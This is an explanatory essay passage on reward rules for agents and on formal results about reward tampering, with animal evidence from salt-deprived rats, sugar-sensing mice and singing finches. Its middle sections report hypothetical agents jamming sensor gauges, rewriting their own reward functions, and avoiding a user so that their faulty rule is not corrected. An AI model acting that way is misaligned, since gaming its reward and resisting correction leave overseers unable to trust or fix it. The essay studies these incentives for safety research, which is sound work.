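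The agent also has to estimate relief correctly. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward for food depends on how much the agent expects the food to reduce its hunger, judging by taste and smell, because digestion takes too long. They say the equivalence holds only while this estimate is unbiased. An agent that overestimates how much a sweetener will reduce its hunger will seek reward at the expense of stability.

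### The connection to reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards that guide a learner towards its goal, ideally without distracting it from that goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer can choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

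This never changes which policy is optimal. Any other reward for moving between states may change the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

Drive reduction almost has it. If the potential is minus the drive, then $F = D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}$, and a little algebra gives

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = F - (1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$$

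For the meal at a hunger of 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.9, $F$ is 0.559 and the second term subtracts 0.009, giving a reward of 0.55. Nearly all the reward for eating therefore comes from $F$, which has no influence on which policy is best. That depends on the second term, the small penalty for remaining drive. With a discount factor of 1, the penalty disappears and only shaping is left, which is why such an agent has no reason to eat sooner rather than later.

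The agent could therefore do without any reward for relief. A signal of $-(1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$ on every step would have the same optimal policies in an endless life, but it might be harder to learn from. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its value estimates. Rewarding relief is therefore like starting the agent with low value estimates for hungry states before it has experienced any, which may help it learn. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several rewards for keeping a simulated body stable, and the difference in drive performed best.

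Curiosity rewards usually lack the safe form, so adding them to a task can change the best policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert them. Roughly, the agent receives its curiosity rewards during an episode, and the method subtracts their total on the last step. In two small grid worlds, this prevented the agent from settling on a poor policy. But the method assumes that the agent also has a task reward. If a robot had only curiosity rewards, the conversion would cancel them and leave it nothing to maximise.

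### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The robot with needs had one need of a different kind, to have no unseen rooms on its map. Researchers have proposed more general rules for curiosity. Belikov's tutorial and research proposal, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes four that matter here.

The simplest is prediction error, which already drove the agent in Barto and Şimşek's playroom. With a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action, the reward is the size of the mistake:

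$$r_t = \| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \|$$

Suppose the robot expects a brightness of 20 in the kitchen and measures 80. It receives a reward of 60. After enough visits, it expects 80 and receives no reward. Now suppose a faulty hallway lamp switches at random between 0 and 100. The robot's best guess is 50, which is wrong by 50 every time, so it can receive a reward of 50 per step for as long as it watches the lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

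Learning progress is meant to solve this problem by rewarding improvement instead of error. In its simple form, the reward is the error before an update of the model minus the error after it:

$$r_t = \| s_{t+1} - f_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t) \| - \| s_{t+1} - f_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t) \|$$

Suppose each update moves the robot's guess a tenth of the way to the latest reading. In the kitchen, its guess goes from 20 to 26, so the error falls from 60 to 54 and the robot gets a reward of 6. On the next visit it gets 5.4. The rewards from all the visits can never total more than 60, because the sum telescopes, as it does for the drive.

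Belikov considers learning progress safe from noise, but the simple formula is safe only if the model stops adjusting to the noise. If the robot guesses 50 for the lamp and reads 100, its guess moves to 55, and the error on that reading falls from 50 to 45. The robot earns a reward of 5 although it has learned nothing useful, and it will earn about as much from the next flicker. Shrinking the updates over time would fix this, as would testing the model on readings it has not just learned from. Forgetting causes a similar problem. If training in other rooms spoils the robot's guess about the kitchen, the formula doesn't subtract the loss, so the robot can earn reward again for relearning the same thing.

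Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let $b(z)$ be the probability that the agent gives to a possible fact $z$ before the observation and $b'(z)$ the probability afterwards. The reward is

$$r = \sum_z b'(z) \log_2 \frac{b'(z)}{b(z)}$$

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the charging dock is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. If the robot finds it in the first room it tries, it earns $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If that room is empty, the robot earns $\log_2 (4/3)$, about 0.42 bits, because three rooms remain. The robot earns exactly 2 bits in total by the time it knows where the dock is, whatever order it searches in, and looking again earns nothing.

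An agent gains no information from the flicker of a faulty lamp as long as it treats the flicker as meaningless. The total information it can gain is limited only if the facts stay the same. Belikov gives the example of a fair die, where each throw yields about 2.58 bits of new information. An agent that treats the result as a fact worth knowing can keep throwing dice forever. Whether it gets stuck this way depends on which facts its designer put into its model of the world.

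### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position where its actions make a difference. It measures how much information the agent's choice of action carries about the next state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a|s)} \big[ H(S'|s) - H(S'|A,s) \big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the next state. The first term is large if the agent can reach many different states. The second is large if the agent can't predict the result of its own action, which lowers empowerment. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on the agent's situation and not on what it then does.

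In the middle of an open grid, a robot that can move up, down, left or right can reach four different cells. Each action has one certain result, so the second term is zero and the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the four actions run into a wall, so the robot can only reach two neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If its wheels slip so badly that every action sends it to a random neighbour, its empowerment is zero, even in the middle of the grid. The robot can't control the faulty lamp either, so the lamp adds nothing to its empowerment.

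An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss control that takes several actions. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two choices between 0 and 1, and a light comes on only if the choices differ. If the agent chooses at random, knowing either choice alone doesn't help predict the light, so the one-step values add up to zero. The two choices together determine the light, so the two-step value is 1 bit. A designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look, and longer sequences of actions are much harder to evaluate.

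An agent rewarded for empowerment can also get stuck. Belikov suggests that it might keep playing with a switch that has many settings, or fill a notebook with random symbols, since each symbol is a predictable result of its own choice. He doubts that a better reward formula can solve this and proposes making energy scarce instead. If a low battery makes the robot's movements erratic, its empowerment falls, so it has a reason to leave the switch and recharge even though no rule mentions charging.

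### Active inference

Active inference replaces reward with fixed preferences over observations. The designer, or evolution, gives the agent a probability distribution that favors certain observations, such as a nearly full battery, and the agent acts to avoid observations with high surprise, $-\ln p$, under that distribution. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own model by assuming that an internal state has probability proportional to $e^{-D(h)}$. Surprise then equals drive, apart from a constant, and a hunger of 0.8 is about half as probable as no hunger. They see the two theories as similar in spirit but different in method, because active inference uses approximate statistical inference and needs no reward signal. This surprise differs from the kind a curious agent seeks, which comes from events its model failed to predict. An agent built to expect a full battery will keep charging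 even if it can predict exactly how the battery would run down.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it reads | Is the total limited? | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | Gauges of the agent's needs | Yes, by the starting drive | Any work that doesn't relieve a need |
| Prediction error | Observations and the model's predictions | Not if the world contains noise | Whether the surprise matters to anyone |
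| Learning progress | Prediction errors before and after an update | Yes, if the agent neither forgets nor chases noise | Which skills are worth learning |
| Information gain | Beliefs before and after an observation | Yes, if the facts stay the same | What the information is for |
| Empowerment | A model of what the agent's actions do | Only for each step | What to do with the control |
| Active inference | Observations and fixed preferences | Surprise has a minimum on each step | Anything missing from the preferences |

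Some built-in rules limit the total reward an agent can collect because they reward changes in something that can run out, such as hunger or ignorance. Rules based on prediction error or empowerment reward the agent at every step for being in a certain situation, so it can find a rewarding situation and stay there.

The rules do not refer to clean floors, and they refer to others' welfare only if the designer adds it. In simulations, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) found that agents with homeostatic rewards learned to help each other only when one agent's needs were linked to another's. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards based on a regulated bodily variable, which excludes social rewards and novelty.

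A designer can combine rules to fill some of these gaps. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin consider needs and curiosity complementary, since a curious agent may find food sooner. But the designer has to weight the rules, and the right weights depend on the discount factor. Suppose the robot's only need is for charge, and this need can never exceed 1. In an endless life, the best and worst possible returns from drive reduction then differ by at most 1, whatever the discount factor. But if the robot earns 2 bits of empowerment on every step, its return from empowerment is 20 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the designer balanced the two rules at 0.9 and then raised the discount factor to give the robot a longer planning horizon, the robot might play with a light switch instead of recharging its battery.

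## Formal results on agents that can tamper with their own reward

Even with well-chosen weights, the robot with needs can earn reward without charging by jamming its battery gauge at full. The cap on reward from drive reduction does not deter it. Suppose the robot's only need is for charge, its drive is $D = h^2$, and its need $h$ is 0.8. A short stay at the dock lowers the need by 0.5 and earns 0.55, after which the need starts to grow again. Jamming the gauge earns 0.64, the highest total the cap allows, and the gauge never again shows the need growing.

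A rule inside the agent can still give it a reason to tamper. Mathematical work on idealized agents suggests that the incentive depends more on what the agent applies the rule to than on where the rule is. The agent could apply it to the signal it will receive, the observations it will make, or the state of the world it predicts.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent change its own observations however it likes. On every step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result.

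The agents in these results are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it. The variations differ mainly in their utility functions, which give each history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1.

| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
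|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1 on every step |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with an easy sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use of it |

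The reinforcement learner needs only moderate confidence that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box. Its expected reward per step is at least $P$ if it uses the box and at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$ if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. This threshold is two-thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$ and about 91 per cent when $\bar r = 0.9$.

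The goal-seeker is closest to an agent with a built-in rule. It receives no external rewards because its goal is part of its own utility function. But the goal is defined on observations, and the utility of reaching it halves with every step of delay. If the agent can fake success with the box in three steps and would need ten to achieve it, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128.

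The knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the box because the box can show only the output of a program the agent wrote itself, which teaches it nothing about the outside world. Its aim resembles information gain. An agent rewarded for prediction error might behave differently. If the box can produce sequences that the agent's model never learns, the agent can use the box to keep earning reward, as in the noisy-television problem.

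Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" here rather than full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. They also consider a world that can change the agent's program. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can get a reward of 1 on every step for as long as its program survives, so it only has to protect the program. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

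Under drive reduction, by contrast, once the robot has jammed its gauge, every later reward is zero, whether it keeps running or shuts down. Unless its designer has added a penalty for death, it has no reason to defend itself or even to keep its battery charged.

### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should score the world as the agent believes it to be. He writes that when his dogs are out of sight, he still believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. His judgement comes from a mental model, so a recording of happy dogs would not improve it.

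The agent first learns a model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states and $u_q$ is the utility of that sequence. If the robot jams its gauge after hours of driving, its model still gives a high probability to a low battery, so the jam earns it nothing.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent observes a variable that stays true or false for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. By watching, it can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. It can also overwrite its observations, but it would then lose track of the variable and average 0.5. The agent can learn that the variable and the observation are separate, because the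 old value comes back whenever it stops overwriting.

Hibbard's other example uses a pattern that breaks at random on 1 per cent of steps, which gives the agent a reason to keep watching. Hibbard concedes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would place no extra value on further observations. Both examples also reward correct guesses, which makes information unusually valuable. They show that the method can work, but Hibbard does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

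The rule must refer to part of a model that the agent has not learned yet, so the designer also has to supply a description, such as "battery charge", and hope that it matches the right part of the finished model. If the gauge was always accurate during training, the robot's model may have a single variable for the reading and the charge. The rule would then attach to that variable, and jamming the gauge would look to the robot like charging the battery. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and worse problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross errors, but a robot that confuses its gauge with its battery can operate for years without any trouble.

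Hibbard also proves that a self-modifying agent will not rewrite its utility function. The agent judges each possible rewrite by its current utility function, and by that standard no successor does better than one that keeps the function. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, a world that can neither read nor change the agent's program, and an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement.

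### Learning what someone else wants

A designer can let the agent learn its utility function instead of fixing it in advance. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, as Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. Such an agent is called a value learner. Faking a reward doesn't directly satisfy it, because it treats its observations as evidence about which utility function is right.

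The agent may still have a reason to fake the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn values have a motive to steer what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has none. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a numerical example. A chess program is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 to the person it serves and one-third sure that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the program loses honestly, its expected utility is

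$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

It should therefore prefer the neutral position. But if it loses and also sets its reward sensor to read +1, it will conclude that losing was always worth +1, so it expects a utility of 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by limiting the program's actions. Write $B(r \mid s)$ for the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ for the probability, given its present beliefs about utility, that $s$ is really worth $r$. The agent may take an action only if

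$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. With the rigged sensor, the program is certain to observe +1, while it gives only a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. The two numbers differ, so the action is forbidden. The designer doesn't need to list the ways of rigging a sensor.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent's calculation no longer includes the observed reward, only the expected utility of the state under its current beliefs. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as seeing milk in the fridge should change someone's beliefs about whether there is milk, though deciding to look should not. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always gave itself a fake reward of 3, the maximum. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, which under most settings did not include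 faking the reward.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate. How to guarantee this in general is an open question. Everitt and Hutter add that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion, so an agent that learned one of those would delude itself.

Value learning is also a poor fit for the robot with needs, because it assumes that someone has wishes for the agent to discover, when the robot's rule is already its final standard.

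### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. Function tampering changes the program that computes the reward. Input tampering changes the relationship between the world and the information that program receives. For example, a self-driving car might use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. A cleaning robot that earns reward by filling its bin from a flowerpot does neither, because its sensor and reward function both work as built.

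Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to cause an event as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through the event to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the incentive, since an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

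For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the reward function in force at that time. The agent's actions can affect the reward by changing the state, as the designer intends, or by changing $\Theta$, which is tampering. In a small grid world, the agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area, but it can step on tiles that change the reward for each. The best policy for an ordinary learner is to set both rewards to +1 and then collect both diamonds and rocks.

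The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge predicted futures by the present rule. At time $k$, the agent chooses its action to maximize

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The present rule is already in place when the agent acts, so none of its actions can change the rule it is using.

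In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested reward tampering in a grid world where the agent could change the rules by pushing words around. A standard learner soon found that it could earn more reward by tampering. An agent that followed its current reward rule earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

Such an agent must be able to compute how its rule would score a situation that has not happened. I think built-in rules have an advantage here, because the robot can apply $D = h^2$ to a hypothetical battery level. If a person hands out the rewards instead, the robot first has to learn to predict them, and its predictions may be wrong.

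### One rule in three agents

The present rule doesn't prevent input tampering if the agent applies it to predicted gauge readings. Suppose three robots all have the rule $D = h^2$, a need of 0.8 and one action left. Each can recharge, jam the gauge at full, or rewrite the rule so that it gives a reward of 10 whatever happens. The signal maximizer chooses whatever will produce the largest reward signal. The observation scorer applies its present rule to the gauge reading it expects, and the state scorer applies its present rule to the battery charge it expects.

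| | Recharge | Jam the gauge | Rewrite the rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need shown on the gauge afterwards | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Real need afterwards | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Signal maximizer's score | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | Rewrite the rule |
| Observation scorer's score | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0 | Jam the gauge |
| State scorer's score | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | Recharge |

All three robots have the same rule in the same place, but only the state scorer recharges, and that depends on its model. If its model gave a 90 per cent chance that jamming the gauge filled the battery, it would expect a score of $0.9 \times 0.64 = 0.576$ and jam the gauge. It recharges only if its model puts that chance below about 86 per cent.

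Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that rewards based on an agent's beliefs solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One model might represent "90 per cent sure the battery is full" as (0.9, 0.1) and an updated model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old order would then reward the opposite behaviour.

### Protecting the rule from correction

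An agent that judges the future by its present rule may resist any change to that rule, including a repair. Suppose the maker plans to give the robot a fourth need, for clean floors. The robot expects to score 0.5 tomorrow under its present rule if nothing changes. With the new need, it would spend part of the day cleaning and score only 0.3 by the present rule. If the robot takes this difference into account, it will avoid its maker to prevent the change.

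Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for such an agent to plan. The first kind of agent predicts that a new rule would change its later actions. In a version of the grid world where the initial rule wrongly rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. The second kind plans as though its present rule will always control its actions. It has no reason to seek or avoid the user, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. In the robot's case, the second kind of agent would expect 0.5 whether or not it met its maker.

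An agent that ignores future changes to its rule also does nothing to protect the rule from accidents. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent ignores such changes, even if no one intended it. Q-learning may ignore them because its update assumes that the agent will take the best action next. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account. According to a comment in the forum discussion *value learners and wireheading*, people call an agent that binds its future selves far-sighted if they share its values, and self-sabotaging if they don't.

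These results depend on three assumptions:

- The rule is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent whose rule others can read might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The rule reveals nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise an agent that plans for rule changes might alter its rule just to learn from the user's reaction.
- The score depends on the state of the world and not on which rule will be in force at the time.

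A robot with needs could easily violate the first assumption. If computing the rule uses power, for example, the rule affects the battery directly, so the robot has a reason to switch to a rule that uses less.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

The proofs apply to agents that already maximize a given objective, in settings where time is divided into steps and the boundary between agent and world is clear. AIXI and its relatives also have unlimited computing power. Everitt and colleagues leave incentives from intrinsic objectives to future work, so their results don't automatically cover curiosity or empowerment. They also set aside the possibility that training produces an agent with a different objective. An agent without an incentive to tamper may still do so by mistake.

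Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training usually produces an aim other than reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without finishing the task rather than finish the task without getting reward. He expects most trained agents not to be reward optimizers, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not involve reasoning about reward.

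Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens habits such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot discovers that the button causes the reward. It has never earned reward for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. If it cares about tidying by then, it may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. The robot would then be following the present rule, except that it has learned the standard it protects. The same drawback applies, because the robot would probably want control of the button to stop anyone changing its values, as Quintin Pope remarks in a comment Turner quotes.

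Turner answers the usual reply, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if every reward comes from reaching a red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about food and friends.

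In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly, without a model of the world. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The update makes an action more likely in proportion to the return $G$ that followed it, so the payoff from jamming a gauge does not affect any update until the robot has jammed one. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy do not show that a real agent would learn to jam the gauge, because they require far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

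A robot may still hit the button by accident early in training, and the update would then make it do so more often. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does. This is hard to do with a robot that has needs, because it carries its gauges everywhere. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating a reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

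Agents that plan raise a more basic objection. An agent that predicts its own reward signal and searches for actions that will raise it is a signal maximizer, and it can discover tampering without having tried it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue that a learner whose model predicts the effect of tampering can learn to tamper. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward and that the choice of algorithm might matter, but he thinks the main lessons also apply to agents with models. A planner's behaviour depends partly on how it predicts reward. If the gauge was accurate throughout training, "reward follows charge" and "reward follows the reading" fit the data equally well, and their predictions differ only when the robot considers jamming the gauge.

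A commenter on Turner's essay agrees that trained policies are probably not purely optimizing anything. The commenter is sceptical of the particular departures Turner describes, since deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

Language models also complicate the argument because they are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a model already trained on text. The leading models that OpenAI described in July 2026 had reasoned about their graders during training, and Turner says that training can strengthen thoughts about reward if they precede a reward. This counts against assuming that such thoughts will be absent, but it does not show that these models would give up a finished task for a higher score, which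 is Turner's test.

Turner thinks the strongest remaining evidence that agents can come to value reward itself is that some people value it strongly and many value it weakly.

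## Evidence from animals

An animal's own brain has to determine which outcomes are worth repeating. Neuroscientists can study how it does this by changing the animal's needs, delivering food straight to its stomach, or stimulating its neurons directly.

### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

Under drive reduction, an outcome's value depends on what the body needs at the time. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played before each dose of a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats got the liquid whether or not they touched a lever. After at least 50 pairings,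 they nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, while treating the other two levers as before. They had not yet tasted the salt in this state. When they did, later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, as on any earlier day. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution again.

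An agent that relied on stored values, like the Q-learning robot, would not have done this, because it would have given the salt lever a low value during training and kept that value until it tasted the salt in its new state. The rats seem to have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, and then judged that taste by their current need. Everitt and colleagues' agents do something similar when they apply their current rule to a predicted outcome.

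Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues published in 2009 in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, the attraction of a cue is

$$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$$

Here $r$ is the value the animal learned in training and $\kappa$ represents the state of its brain and body. In the training state $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the attraction equals the learned value. If $r$ is −2 and salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 150, the attraction becomes about +3. Multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make the lever attractive. $\kappa$ must be specific to salt, since adding 5 to the value of every cue would also have made the third lever attractive.

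The experiment measured attraction to a lever, not reinforcement. No salt arrived in the first test, so nothing rewarded the rats' behaviour. In other experiments, rats had to get salt by performing an action they had learned earlier, and many did so only after tasting salt again while salt-deficient. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses this apparent contradiction. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their lever mattered because it was a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. A need may therefore immediately change the value of an outcome without changing every decision that depends on that value.

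### What the rule for food detects

A rule that rewards food needs some way to detect food. Keramati and Gutkin's model relies on taste and smell, so it could keep rewarding calorie-free sweeteners indefinitely. Real mice learn to prefer sugar over an equally sweet, calorie-free solution within 48 hours, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review of research on sweetness.

Food can reinforce behavior even when an animal can't taste its sweetness. *Intravascular Food Reward* describes animals with no working sense of sweetness that were given two bottles to drink from. They learned to prefer the side with sucrose (ordinary sugar) but developed no preference for the side with sucralose (an artificial sweetener). Drinking sucrose also raised dopamine levels in their nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation. Many neuroscientists associate dopamine, a chemical messenger, with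 reward signals.

Other experiments bypass the mouth. *Learning of food preferences* reports that mice will lick an empty spout if licking triggers an infusion of sucrose or glucose into the stomach. The review also describes work by Fernandes and colleagues, who found that mice will press a lever for stomach infusions of sucrose, and that mice with impaired dopamine neurons press less. In these experiments, sugar in the stomach acts as a reinforcer.

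However, mice do not keep licking for fructose, even though it supplies about as much energy as glucose, so the rule seems to respond to something narrower than calories. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* compared glucose with a similar molecule that activates the same sugar transporters in the gut but can't be used by the body for energy. Mice strongly preferred flavours paired with glucose. Glucose also raised dopamine when delivered directly into the vein that carries nutrients from the gut to the liver, while the unusable molecule did not.

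These results suggest that the body detects whether it can use the sugar. But *Sweet Taste Is Complex* mentions that one unusable sugar still activates sensory nerves in the gut, so part of the system may respond to mere contact with sugar. When researchers silenced these nerves, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar, but they were still attracted to sweetness. Mice therefore appear to have at least two mechanisms, an innate attraction to sweet tastes and a slower one that learns from nutrients.

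Experimenters can fake the nutrient signal. The study *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* used light to activate a group of neurons while mice drank sucralose. The mice then preferred sucralose to sucrose, reversing their normal choice, although sucralose gave them no energy. Mice without these neurons had no preference for sucrose over sucralose. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, activating the neurons with light is input tampering.

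### Learning to sing without a prize

A young male zebra finch learns to sing without receiving food, salt or anything else he needs from the outside world as a reward. He memorizes an adult tutor's song, typically by the age of 35 days, then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether the brains of 26 adult finches treat a wrong note like a missing reward. A computer played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over a chosen syllable about 44 per cent of the times a bird sang it, so the bird heard itself sing badly. The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons, and found 17 that responded to these errors.

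After a distorted syllable, the firing rate of these 17 neurons fell by an average of 75 per cent. When the computer left the syllable undistorted, their firing rate rose by an average of 77 per cent, just after the distortion would have come. The bird sang the same syllable in both cases, and the only difference was that no noise played on the undistorted trials.

This pattern looks like the prediction error in Q-learning, the bracketed term that compares what the agent got with what it expected. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67 per cent when they left the first syllable undistorted, but by only 22 per cent when they left the second undistorted, where the bird had less reason to expect distortion. The drops in firing after distortion did not differ in this way.

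Distortion counted as an error only while the bird was singing. When the researchers played recordings of distorted and normal song to birds that were not singing, the 17 neurons responded the same way to both, so the birds' dislike of the noise is unlikely to explain the neurons' response during singing. The birds also learned to avoid the distortion. They began to sing a syllable higher when the computer distorted only its low-pitched versions, and lower when it distorted only the high-pitched ones.

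Distorted feedback is artificial, so Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues studied six young male birds learning to sing without it in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (2025). A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in Area X, a brain region involved in learning song. For each of 25 syllables, the researchers calculated how close each attempt was to the bird's adult version, compared with his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25.

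Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. The researchers worked out which direction of change in sound went with more dopamine during a run of 150 attempts. Over the next 600 attempts, the song tended to change in that direction.

These findings alone do not show that the brain was comparing the song with the tutor's. If dopamine reinforced arbitrary variations, the song would drift towards them, so those variations would also end up closer to the adult song. But when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that contained the element came with more dopamine, which is harder to explain that way. Kasdin and colleagues later corrected the paper because a file conversion error had affected 15.9 per cent of the audio data. They redid every analysis and amended some of the text, but say in the *Author correction* that the conclusions stand. The figures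 here come from the original version.

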